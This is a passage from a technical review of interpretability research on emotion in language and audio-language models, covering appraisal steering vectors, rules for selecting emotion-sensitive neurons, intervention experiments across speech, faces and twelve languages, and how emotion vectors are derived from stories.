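Here $P_{-a}$ projects a vector onto the span of the other appraisal vectors. For example, if the pleasantness vector is (3, 1) and the only other appraisal vector is (0, 1), the adjusted pleasantness vector is (3, 0).

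Adding these vectors at layer 9 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B changed its answers much as the theory predicts. Raising pleasantness led to more answers of joy and pride, and lowering it led to more sadness, guilt and anger. Raising others' responsibility made anger more common, and lowering it made guilt more common. Raising others' responsibility while lowering pleasantness also increased anger.

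This closely resembles the reuse that the CLIP sums suggested, because one vector for pleasantness affects at least five emotions in a sensible way. The parts are also closer to what the emotions mean, since "unpleasant and someone else's fault" explains anger better than "success + grumpy" explains jealousy.

The effect of adding the appraisal vectors depended on the layer. In early layers the results didn't fit the theory, and in late layers there was no effect. The similarity between appraisal and emotion vectors also fell to almost zero by the final layer. The model may compute the emotion from appraisals and then stop relating the two. But steering with other vectors also fails in late layers, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence for this explanation.

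Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or even result from them. The pleasantness vector could be little more than a mixture of the vectors for joy and pride minus those for sadness and anger, since texts with those labels have very different pleasantness ratings. Removing the other appraisals from the vector doesn't remove the emotions from it. A stricter test would be whether the vector separates mildly unpleasant from very unpleasant situations among texts about anger.

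Models can also name emotions well without making much use of appraisals. *CAREBench* (2026) compared how models and people changed their emotion ratings when an appraisal changed. For the main appraisals, such as whether an event suits a person's goals, most models changed their ratings as appraisal theory predicts. But Llama, which predicted negative emotions reasonably well, was noticeably less sensitive to changed appraisals than Claude, GPT and Qwen.

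Appraisals might explain what happens between the "killing" neurons and the "angry" neurons in Qwen3-VL-4B. A killing could lead to anger, fear or sadness, depending on who is responsible and who is in danger. If the model makes these judgements, adding a vector for another person's responsibility in the middle layers while showing it the same violent picture should make the text angrier, not just more unpleasant.

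## Selecting emotion-sensitive neurons by score and testing them by intervention

Circuit studies often start from an emotion vector and look for the neurons that produce it, which makes their scores partly circular. A simpler method is to count how often each neuron is active for each emotion and keep the most selective neurons. In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied this method to audio-language models, which take speech as input and produce text, and tested the selected neurons by deactivating and amplifying them.

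### Counting how often a neuron fires

Each MLP neuron in these models has a gate, a number that scales the neuron's output. Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as firing at a token position if its gate is above zero. Its firing probability for emotion $e$ is

$$P_e = \frac{K_e}{T_e}$$

where $T_e$ is the number of token positions in all the examples of that emotion and $K_e$ is the number at which the neuron fires. The count ignores strength, so a gate of 0.01 counts as much as a gate of 5.

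The contrastive margin is a neuron's highest firing probability minus its second-highest. The neuron gets this score for its top emotion and zero for every other. For example, a neuron that fires with probability 0.42 for anger, 0.30 for fear and 0.25 for happiness scores 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 for anger. The rule comes from *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which used it to find neurons that matter for questions about particular cultures. The rule isolated these neurons well in two models but much less well in a third.

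The January study compared the margin with three older rules that use the same probabilities:

- Activation probability ranks neurons by $P_e$ alone.
- Activation entropy is the measure that Shu and colleagues used for learned features, without the division by log 6. Here it applies to a neuron's firing probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and low values again mean a preference for few emotions.
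- Mean deviation is $|P_e - \bar P|$, the distance between a neuron's probability for one emotion and its average over all of them.

The four rules can disagree completely. In this invented example, each one selects a different neuron for anger, shown in bold.

| Neuron (invented) | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Entropy | Mean deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers anger | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.10 | **0.12** |
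| Nearly always active | **0.95** | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rarely active | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | **0.56** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prefers anger and fear | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.96 | **0.11** | 0.01 |

Activation probability tends to rank highest the neurons that are active for everything. Entropy depends only on proportions, so it can give a high rank to a neuron that hardly ever fires. The margin avoids both problems, but it is close to zero for the neuron that anger and fear share, which is the best candidate for a reusable part. Neuron sets chosen by margin will therefore make emotions look more separate than they are in the model.

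### The test on three audio-language models

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three speech datasets: IEMOCAP (conversations between pairs of speakers), MELD (group conversations) and MSP-Podcast. All three datasets had labels for anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. The fifth label was frustration for IEMOCAP and surprise for the other two. For each clip, the model chose from a numbered list of the five emotions, whose order changed every time. The test sets had 200 clips per emotion for IEMOCAP and MELD and 500 for MSP-Podcast.

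The researchers counted how often neurons fired on a separate set of clips, using only those the model had answered correctly, because wrong answers would blur the statistics. For each emotion, they selected the highest-scoring 0.5% of the language model's MLP neurons, which would be 2,500 in a model with 500,000. They then deactivated these neurons or multiplied their gates. As a control, they did the same to five random sets of the same size and averaged the results.

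The main measure is the self–cross gap. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, define it for each emotion. Let $A_e$ be the unmodified model's accuracy on clips of emotion $e$, and $A_{m \to e}$ its accuracy on the same clips when researchers intervene on the neurons for emotion $m$. With $n$ emotions,

$$\text{gap}(e) = \underbrace{\big(A_{e \to e} - A_e\big)}_{\text{self-effect}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq e}\big(A_{m \to e} - A_e\big)}_{\text{cross-effect}}$$

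Suppose deactivating the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry clips by 14 points, while deactivating other emotions' neurons raises it by 1 point on average, so the gap is −15. Deactivation should produce a clearly negative gap and steering a positive one. A gap near zero means the anger neurons matter no more for anger than the other sets do. The self-effect also has to be large, because a self-effect of −1 and a cross-effect of +9 would give a gap of −10 even though deactivating the neurons barely changes accuracy on their own emotion.

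The table shows the effects of deactivation in percentage points, averaged over the datasets, as self-effect / cross-effect / gap.

| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (one effect only) | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Activation probability | −7.6 / −7.3 / −0.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 / 0.8 | −34.6 / −35.3 / 0.7 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 / 0.1 | −6.5 / −1.9 / −4.6 |
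| Mean deviation | −13.1 / 0.2 / −13.3 | −13.6 / −1.3 / −12.4 | −15.2 / −2.0 / −13.2 |
| Contrastive margin | −13.5 / 1.8 / −15.3 | −11.7 / 0.4 / −12.1 | −14.6 / 0.7 / −15.3 |

The margin did best in two models, and mean deviation was slightly ahead in Kimi-Audio. Unlike the other two rules, both give neurons higher scores for a large difference between emotions. That difference is necessary for finding neurons specific to one emotion. In Audio Flamingo 3, intervening on the neurons selected by activation probability lowered accuracy from about 54% to 19%, roughly chance for five options, but it did so for every emotion.

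The size of the effect depends on the speech dataset. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap for the margin was −23.0 on MELD and −7.8 on MSP-Podcast. Neurons selected on one dataset often affected the same emotion on another, though unevenly. Deactivating more than 0.5% of neurons increased the damage to the chosen emotion but also to the others.

These results may partly reflect a change in how readily the model gives a particular answer. Deactivating anger neurons, for example, may make it less likely to answer "anger" without making it much worse at recognizing anger. Deactivating the neurons selected by the margin lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 13.5 points on the matched emotion but raised it by about 1.75 points on each of the other four, so its accuracy over all five fell by only (13.5 − 4 × 1.75) / 5 = 1.3 points.

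Signal detection theory can separate these possibilities by including false alarms, here the share of other clips that the model wrongly calls angry. If $H$ is the share of angry clips it recognises and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, its sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve. Suppose the model recognises 50% of angry clips with 20% false alarms, and deactivation changes these figures to 36% and 11%. Its accuracy on angry clips has dropped by 14 points, but $d'$ has barely changed, going from 0.84 to 0.87.

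Steering had smaller effects. Amplifying the neurons selected by margin raised accuracy on the matched emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points, with gaps of 2.8 to 4.1. This isn't a practical way to improve recognition, because researchers must already know the emotion to choose the neurons.

Zhao and colleagues also tried methods that don't require knowing the correct answer, with mixed results. Amplifying the neurons for all emotions together, at the highest strength, raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on MSP-Podcast from 51.9% to 54.0% but lowered Kimi-Audio's on MELD from 57.4% to 53.2%. Amplifying the neurons for the model's own first answer lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP from 64.6% to 60.6%, perhaps because it reinforced the model's mistakes.

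### Changing the emotion in generated speech

*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such neurons also affect how a model speaks. Each model heard a neutral recording and had to repeat the sentence in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. Most attempts failed even without intervention. One of two automatic judges, Qwen3-Omni-30B, recognised the intended emotion in 16% of Kimi-Audio's attempts, 12% of Qwen2.5-Omni's and 8% of MiniCPM-o 4.5's.

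The researchers counted firing only in successful attempts. A success needed a judge to recognise the right emotion and a word error rate of at most 15%, where

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the original}}$$

They again selected 0.5% of the neurons, using up to 50 successes per emotion, and the margin again gave the best results overall. The table shows the effects of amplifying the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. Gains are in percentage points, and a separate program rated naturalness from 1 to 5.

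| Gate multiplied by | Gain, emotion2vec judge | Gain, Qwen3-Omni judge | Word error rate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | – | – | 19.0% | 4.00 |
| 1.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3% | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7% | 4.00 |
| 2 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7% | 3.99 |
| 3 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7% | 3.91 |

Doubling the gates of random neurons raised the match by only 0.5 points according to one judge and not at all according to the other. The selected neurons therefore affect the emotion. But tripling their gates produced about two word errors for every word in the original sentence, which is possible because the model can add words. The speech sounded hardly less natural, even though its content was badly wrong.

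The results were weaker in the other models. In Kimi-Audio, doubling the gates raised the match by 1.2 points according to one judge and 7.7 according to the other. MiniCPM-o showed no clear effect.

Twenty people listened to pairs of Qwen2.5-Omni clips, one from the unmodified model and one made with doubled gates. They chose the modified clip as the better match for the emotion 62% of the time, chose the unmodified one 27% of the time, and were otherwise undecided. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an automatic judge, but the listeners rated only the emotion, and nearly a third of the words were wrong at this strength.

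The effect also depended on the speaker. For voices not used to select the neurons, the gain remained strong for anger but was close to zero for happiness.

Another weakness is the small number of successes. The emotion2vec judge classified only 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni's angry attempts as angry. If the same judge filtered the examples, only one or two of the 1,200 recordings available for selection would have counted as angry successes.

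Zhao and colleagues then selected neurons again, using successes judged by people rather than by a program. Only about a fifth of the neurons were the same, but doubling their gates still raised the match by about 3 points, with less damage to the words. Many different neurons can apparently have similar effects, so these experiments provide better evidence about groups of neurons than about any individual one.

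The useful neurons were all in the language model. The same procedure had no consistent effect on emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module, which turns the language model's output into sound. In the language model, the neurons for expressing emotion were most common in layers 11 to 15, while those for recognising it clustered in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22. The model may therefore use partly different neurons for the two tasks, but the studies also used different recordings. Amplifying the recognition neurons while the model speaks would be a direct test.

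### The same approach in text-only models

Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only language model, show how much the results can depend on the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, generated about 294,000 short dialogues, each expressing one of Ekman's six emotions, and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Deactivating the disgust neurons lowered accuracy on disgust from 96% to 37%, but deactivating the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and deactivating the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger.

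Lee and colleagues think other neurons compensate for the missing ones. The selection rule could also be responsible, since selecting neurons by entropy worked poorly on speech. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, removing the disgust neurons no longer reduced accuracy on disgust, but removing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also used entropy to select neurons in the same 8B model, but took their examples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They also looked for neurons for metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. Deactivating the selected neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, which rose by 3.5 points. On the generated dialogues, a very similar method applied to the same model had lowered accuracy for disgust by 59 points.

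Zheng and colleagues concluded that setting neurons to zero is an unreliable test and proposed adaptive masking instead, which weakens the 10% of neurons whose average activation differs most between text expressing the target emotion and other text. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the method strengthens the intervention and repeats the test. On separate test data, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points for every emotion.

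This is weak evidence that the neurons are specific to an emotion, because the method adjusts the intervention until it damages the model. Separate test data doesn't solve the problem, since an intervention that damages the model on one set of sentences will usually damage it on another. A fair comparison would put random neurons through the same adjustment and report the effect on the other emotions.

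### Detecting misleading results

A selected neuron may respond to the answer the model is about to give instead of to the voice. In the simplest case, it would respond to "option 3" regardless of the emotion listed there. Shuffling the options excludes such neurons, because option 3 then stands for a different emotion each time. But shuffling would not exclude a neuron that becomes active once the model has arrived at "anger" as its answer.

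Zhao and colleagues, who compare speech and faces, acknowledge that neurons in late layers may partly encode the choice of answer. They doubt that this explains everything, because neurons selected from speech also affect the same emotion in faces. However, neurons involved in choosing an answer could affect both tasks too. A stricter control would place the answer options after the clip and count firing only during the clip. The options could not affect that count, because each position in these models can use only what came before it.

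Selecting neurons using only examples the model answers correctly makes the problem worse. In those examples the label always matches the model's answer, so a neuron that responds to the emotion in the voice looks the same as one that tracks the answer. Mistakes can distinguish them, because when the model calls an angry clip sad, a neuron that responds to the voice should fire as it does for anger, and one that tracks the answer should fire as it does for sadness.

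Some emotions can also have too few correct answers. In their multilingual study, Zhao and colleagues wanted 50 correct examples of fear in each of eight languages, but MiniCPM-o produced only 36 across all eight, with none in two of them. Reporting the number of examples for each emotion shows where the data are this thin.

If the intervention causes general damage, the cross-effect will be large or intervening on random neurons will cause a similar drop. Random neurons may be too weak a control if the selected neurons fire more often than most, so random neurons with similar firing rates would be better. Another control is an unrelated task, such as transcribing the clip, which should be largely unaffected if the selected neurons are specific to emotion.

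An average cross-effect can also hide overlap between emotions. If deactivating the anger neurons lowered accuracy on fear by 12 points and raised it by 4 on each of three other emotions, the average would be zero. Reporting the effect of every set of neurons on every emotion, as the January study does, avoids this problem.

Overlap alone doesn't show that two emotions depend on the same neurons. In Lee and colleagues' 8B model, the anger and disgust sets overlapped by 48%, yet deactivating the anger set affected anger very differently from how deactivating the disgust set affected disgust. To test for shared dependence, researchers could deactivate only the shared neurons and check whether accuracy falls for both emotions.

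Neutral speech needs separate treatment because "neutral" may be the model's default answer. In the multilingual study, MiniCPM-o labelled 98.8% of neutral clips correctly, mainly because it answered "neutral" so often. Deactivating neurons that prefer neutral speech can't remove such a default. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognising a neutral expression may depend more on the absence of evidence for other emotions than on a pattern of its own. Researchers can detect the bias by counting how often the model calls emotional clips neutral, and can report results with and without the neutral class.

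When steering is strong, experiments need to measure content as well as emotion. In the speech experiment, the strongest setting looked successful by its emotion scores and naturalness ratings, and only the word error rate showed the damage to content. Testing several strengths also helps, because it shows whether the emotion changes before the content does. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this happened only in a narrow range of strengths, where the gain was at most about 2 points.

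## Testing whether speech, faces and different languages use the same neurons

Neurons that affect how a model labels an angry voice might matter only for sound. To test this, researchers select neurons using speech and intervene on them while the model judges faces, or the reverse, with random neurons and neurons for other emotions as controls. Intervening on neurons selected using faces shows how large the effect on faces could be. If the face neurons lower accuracy on angry faces by 20 points and the speech neurons lower it by 10, the speech neurons have half the effect.

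### From voices to faces and back

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which all accept sound and images. The speech came from MSP-Podcast and the faces from AffectNet, a large collection of labelled face photographs. The models chose among anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

For each emotion and each kind of input, the researchers planned to use 100 examples that the model had answered correctly. They selected the 0.5% of the language model's MLP neurons with the highest margin scores, then tested them on 150 other clips and 300 other photographs per emotion. The table shows how deactivating these neurons changed accuracy on the matching emotion, in percentage points, averaged over the five emotions. The random column shows the change in overall accuracy for five random sets of the same number of neurons.

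| Test | Accuracy before | Random neurons | Neurons from the same kind of input | Neurons from the other kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Gemma | 60.47% | −0.28 | −25.80 | −18.07 | 70% |
| Faces, MiniCPM-o | 64.00% | +0.13 | −10.33 | −5.33 | 52% |
| Faces, Qwen | 48.60% | −1.07 | −10.40 | −7.20 | 69% |
| Speech, Gemma | 35.87% | −0.40 | −14.94 | −8.54 | 57% |
| Speech, MiniCPM-o | 27.47% | −0.46 | −5.34 | −4.14 | 78% |
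| Speech, Qwen | 36.93% | +0.06 | −11.73 | −7.33 | 62% |

In Gemma, for example, deactivating the face neurons for an emotion lowered accuracy on faces showing that emotion from 60.47% to 34.67%. Deactivating the speech neurons for the same emotion lowered it to 42.40%, about 70% as large a drop. Deactivating transferred neurons for one emotion changed average accuracy on the other emotions by no more than about 1 point in any model.

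The effect of amplifying neurons also transferred between kinds of input, but less evenly. Multiplying the gates of neurons selected with one kind of input by 1.5 raised accuracy on the matching emotion in another by 1.8 to 6.9 points, while amplifying random neurons slightly lowered overall accuracy. In Gemma, the gain was only about 40% as large as with neurons selected using the same kind of input as the test. In Qwen, amplifying speech neurons improved recognition of emotions in faces slightly more than amplifying face neurons did (3.2 points against 3.0).

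The highest ratio in the table, 78%, is the least reliable. MiniCPM-o's accuracy on speech was only a little above the 20% expected from guessing, and the ratio compares a net loss of 31 correct answers with a net loss of 40, out of 750. The multilingual study by Zhao and colleagues found the same overall accuracy for this model on MSP-Podcast, but it recognised just 2 of 150 fearful clips and 4 of 150 sad ones. At that rate, MiniCPM-o would recognise about 26 of the 1,943 fearful clips in the whole dataset, so its fear neurons for speech were probably identified from far fewer than 100 examples. The results for Gemma and Qwen are better evidence of transfer.

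A ratio below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the remaining neurons are specific to one sense, because changing the dataset can also weaken transfer. When Zhao and colleagues took neurons identified in one speech dataset and tested them on another in January, the effect was uneven and sometimes stronger in one direction than the other. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably. Podcast clips and photographs probably differ more than two speech datasets do, even apart from one being heard and the other seen.

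The speech neurons may respond to what people say rather than how they say it, since someone who sounds angry often uses angry words. The transfer would then be between word meanings and faces. Researchers could check this with recordings of speakers reading the same sentences in every emotion, which Zhao and colleagues used to study generated speech.

### Why a small overlap can still matter

Zhao and colleagues also counted how many neurons the speech and face sets had in common, using the Jaccard index. If two sets each contain a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of a model's $N$ neurons, they share about $r^2N$ neurons, so the expected index is

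$$J_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{r^2N}{2rN - r^2N} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

For $r$ = 0.005, the index expected by chance is about 0.0025. In a model with 500,000 neurons, each set would contain 2,500, and two random sets would share 12 or 13. An index of 0.05 would mean about 238 shared neurons, 19 times as many as expected by chance.

The overlaps were small, but sets for the same emotion generally overlapped more than sets for different emotions, whose overlap index was often near zero. The match was clearest for anger, happiness and sadness in Gemma, for sadness in MiniCPM-o, and for happiness and sadness in Qwen.

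The comparison with different emotions is more informative than the comparison with random sets. Both the speech neurons and the face neurons were more common in the middle and later layers, so they would overlap more than random sets even if they had no emotion in common. For instance, if both selections came from the same tenth of the network, the index expected by chance would rise to about 0.026. But this clustering would increase the overlap for mismatched emotions as much as for matching ones, so it can't explain why the matching sets overlap more.

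The strict cut-off could explain why sets with so few neurons in common have such similar effects. A neuron in the top 0.4% for speech and the top 0.8% for faces belongs to only one of the sets, although it may help with both tasks. Different neurons can also have similar effects by pushing the residual stream in similar directions. Researchers could test these explanations by deactivating the speech neurons that are not in the face set. If face recognition still suffered, the overlap would understate how much the two tasks share.

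Even two selections of neurons for the same emotion in the same model can overlap little. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the automatic judge of generated speech with human judges, the old and new selections were in similar layers, but their average Jaccard index was only 0.118, ranging from 0.071 for surprise to 0.217 for anger. Some selections were based on very few successful examples, so those from larger samples might overlap more. Still, a low overlap between speech and faces isn't good evidence that the model handles them separately.

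### Emotion neurons in twelve languages

The multilingual study by Zhao and colleagues covered four models: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The researchers selected neurons separately for Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu. They used French, German, Persian and Russian only for testing. The study used the same five emotions as the comparison of speech and faces.

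The selected neurons differed greatly between languages. The Jaccard index was below 0.10 for most pairs of languages and reached 0.15 or 0.16 for a few. But the rankings of neurons by score were correlated across languages, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o.

These results are compatible because the top 0.5% is such a small part of the ranking that even related rankings should overlap little there if they are noisy. As a rough guide, if the scores in two languages followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, the top sets would have a Jaccard index of about 0.08. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.01.

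The interventions suggest that much of the difference between languages is noise. In Kimi-Audio, deactivating the English neurons produced a self–cross gap of −13.2 on English and an average of −12.8 on the four test-only languages. The English neurons also had a larger effect on Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali and Polish than the neurons selected in those languages. Transfer was weaker in Qwen, where the gap for the English neurons was −10.5 on English and −6.8 on the test-only languages.

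More examples from the same language didn't help much. In tests with English and Mandarin data, the effects levelled off after about 50 correct examples per emotion. The researchers therefore combined evidence from all eight selection languages. They standardized each neuron's scores within each language and calculated

$$s = \mu - \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average score for an emotion across languages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for inconsistency. Suppose one neuron scores 3 in each of four languages and another scores 8, 2, 1 and 1. Both average 3, but with $\lambda$ = 0.3, the consistent neuron keeps its score of 3 and the other drops to about 2.1.

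The table shows average self–cross gaps on the four test-only languages. For each model, it compares the combined selection with the best single-language selection.

| Model | Deactivated, best single language | Deactivated, combined | Amplified, best single language | Amplified, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.64 (English) | −9.93 | +2.72 (English) | +4.00 |
| Kimi-Audio | −15.02 (Urdu) | −19.31 | +5.15 (Urdu) | +6.34 |
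| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −9.47 (Mandarin) | −9.51 | +5.48 (Mandarin) | +6.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.77 (English) | −7.86 | +3.97 (Mandarin) | +3.64 |

Combining languages clearly helped in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio. It made almost no difference to deactivation in MiniCPM-o, and in Qwen, amplifying the Mandarin neurons worked slightly better than combining languages. The comparison is demanding because nobody could know beforehand which single language would work best, and some were poor choices. In Qwen, for example, the Polish neurons had almost no specific effect on average across the 12 languages.

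The benefit seems to come from averaging over languages rather than from penalising disagreement between them. The effects were strongest with a small penalty and fell almost to the level of random neurons when $\lambda$ was about 3. A heavy penalty can reject a neuron merely because its score is uncertain in a language with few correct examples, and it favours neurons that are equally weak in every language. In all four models, ranking neurons by their weakest language was the least effective way to combine languages for amplification.

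### How much of the response is common to all languages

To estimate how much the languages share, Zhao and colleagues split each neuron's firing probability for language $\ell$ and emotion $e$ into parts:

$$P^{(\ell,e)} = m + u^{(\ell)} + b^{(e)} + \gamma^{(\ell,e)} + \varepsilon^{(\ell,e)}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's usual activity, $u$ is how much its activity shifts with the language regardless of emotion, $b$ is the part of its response to an emotion that is the same in all languages, $\gamma$ is the part that differs between languages, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose a neuron fires 10 percentage points more often for anger in every language, and another 5 points more often for anger only in Italian. The 10 points belong to $b$, and the extra 5 belong mostly to $\gamma$.

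Among the most selective neurons, the common part $b$ accounted for 30% of the emotion-related variance in Qwen, 43% in Audio Flamingo 3, 52% in Kimi-Audio and 59% in MiniCPM-o. The rest came from $\gamma$. These figures are corrected for sampling noise, but the correction changed them by at most 3 percentage points.

The part that differs may not be entirely due to language, because each language had only one dataset, and some datasets contain acted emotions while others contain natural speech. Whether the speech was acted or natural predicted which datasets produced similar activations at least as well as how closely the languages were related. The 30% to 59% could therefore underestimate what the languages share. Testing acted and natural recordings in the same language would help separate the effect of acting from the effect of language.

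An emotion can have a large common part even if deactivating its neurons has little effect. Deactivation had the largest effects on anger, happiness and sadness, but the common part was larger for neutral speech (52%) and fear (50%) than for those three (41% to 43%). The models rarely recognised fear even before deactivation, so their accuracy on it could not fall much.

*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) found a similar mix of shared and language-specific neurons in XLM-R, a text model trained on 100 languages and then fine-tuned to classify emotions in English. The study compared the model's activations for Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences in the layer before the classifier. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were strongly active for the same emotion in all four languages, and about 35% were specific to one.

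The average activations were still highly correlated, from 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch to 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian. The 15% depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active, and a stricter threshold would probably lower it. Singh and colleagues didn't intervene on the neurons, so it is unclear whether the shared ones matter more for the model's answers. The model also classified emotions rather poorly in these languages, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44.

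### A shared emotion or a shared answer

These transfer results have two plausible explanations. The models may represent anger in a way that voices, faces and languages share, or the shared neurons may mainly help the models choose "anger" from a list of answers. Neurons that help choose the answer could explain both the overlap and the transfer between voices and faces. They could also explain the transfer between languages, because the multilingual study used one English prompt for every clip, so the model chose from the same English words whether it heard Urdu or French.

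Zhao and colleagues, who compared speech and faces, reply that they shuffled the options and told the models to answer only with a letter. They add that neurons found using different senses and datasets overlap and have matching effects. They think the neurons in late layers may combine evidence from the face or voice with the choice of a category.

Shuffling the options rules out neurons that simply favour a letter. Such neurons are also an unlikely explanation because the emotion neurons in these studies are all in MLPs. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the answer letter, while MLPs mainly raise the scores of all the options together.

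However, a model may select an answer before it selects the matching letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied this in two text-only models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions. The researchers trained probes to identify the model's choice at different points in the prompt. Just after the last option, the probes could identify the chosen option from activations in the middle layers. They could identify its letter only in later layers, near the point where the model answers. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter.

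The early signal in this experiment tracks the option's position in the list, and Zhao and colleagues also randomized that position. Wong and colleagues also found a general signal for whether an option is correct, and this signal carried over from science questions to simple questions about colours. Damaging such a signal should affect every emotion, so it wouldn't explain the effects specific to anger or sadness. The remaining possibility is that a neuron represents the conclusion "this is anger" and helps the model find that word wherever it appears in the list. Neither shuffling the options nor asking for a letter rules this out.

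As in the January experiments, the model may simply have become less willing to name the emotion, and the accuracy figures don't rule this out either. In Gemma, deactivating the speech neurons for an emotion lowered accuracy on faces showing that emotion by 18.07 points, but raised accuracy on the other four emotions by an average of 0.86 points each. Accuracy over all the faces therefore fell by only (18.07 − 4 × 0.86) / 5 = 2.9 points.

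Both August studies partly address the problem by ignoring instruction tokens when they count how often neurons fire. But the interventions apply at every token position, so deactivating a neuron selected for its response to a voice could still impair the model's performance later, while it is choosing an answer. Researchers could deactivate the neurons only while the model processes the clip or picture and measure how much of the effect remains.

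Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on generating speech, without multiple-choice questions. Deactivating neurons for an emotion made the model less successful at producing speech with that emotion, so emotion neurons aren't only a product of the multiple-choice format. However, these neurons might respond to a word such as "angry", because the instruction named the emotion. They also may not be the neurons that transfer between voices and faces, because the researchers selected them from generated speech.

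A better test would avoid both answer options and emotion words. Zhang and colleagues' picture task, in which a vision-language model continues an unemotional text after seeing an emotional picture, would work well. Researchers could use speech to select anger neurons, deactivate them while the model processes an angry face and continues the text, and have people judge the emotion in the result. If the text became less angry, but texts written after sad or happy faces became no less sad or happy, the neurons would have to do more than help the model choose "anger" from a list.

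## Testing whether text, images and different models share emotion directions

If different neurons can have similar effects by pushing the residual stream in similar directions, it makes sense to study those directions themselves. Researchers test whether emotion vectors from stories match those from faces, whether vectors from different models match, and whether one vector can replace another.

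### From stories to an emotion vector

The usual method for finding emotion directions comes from a study of text by Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They then ran the model on these stories and recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the network, averaging over token positions from the 50th onward because the emotion may not be apparent at the start of a story.

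If $\mu_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, and there are $n$ emotions, the next step is to subtract the average over all of them:

$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The result can still contain things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts. They found the main directions along which its activations varied there, took enough of them to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every $d_e$. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the emotion vector is

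$$v_e = \frac{(I - UU^{\top})\,d_e}{\lVert (I - UU^{\top})\,d_e \rVert}$$

The division gives the vector a length of one, as in the later work by Xing and colleagues.

Suppose a layer has two units whose average activations are (5, 1) for joyful stories and (3, 2) over all emotions, a difference of (2, −1). If neutral texts vary mainly in the second unit, perhaps because it tracks how formal the writing is, removing that direction leaves (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted a neutral copy of each picture. Subtracting the average over emotions requires no matched copies, but every vector then depends on which other emotions are included.

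Sofroniew and colleagues then calculated the main axes along which the 171 vectors differ. The first accounted for about 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second accounted for about 14% and correlated with arousal at 0.66, so the two axes resemble those of CLIP's two-factor emotion atlas. The researchers don't find this surprising and suspect that a simple word-embedding model would give a similar result.

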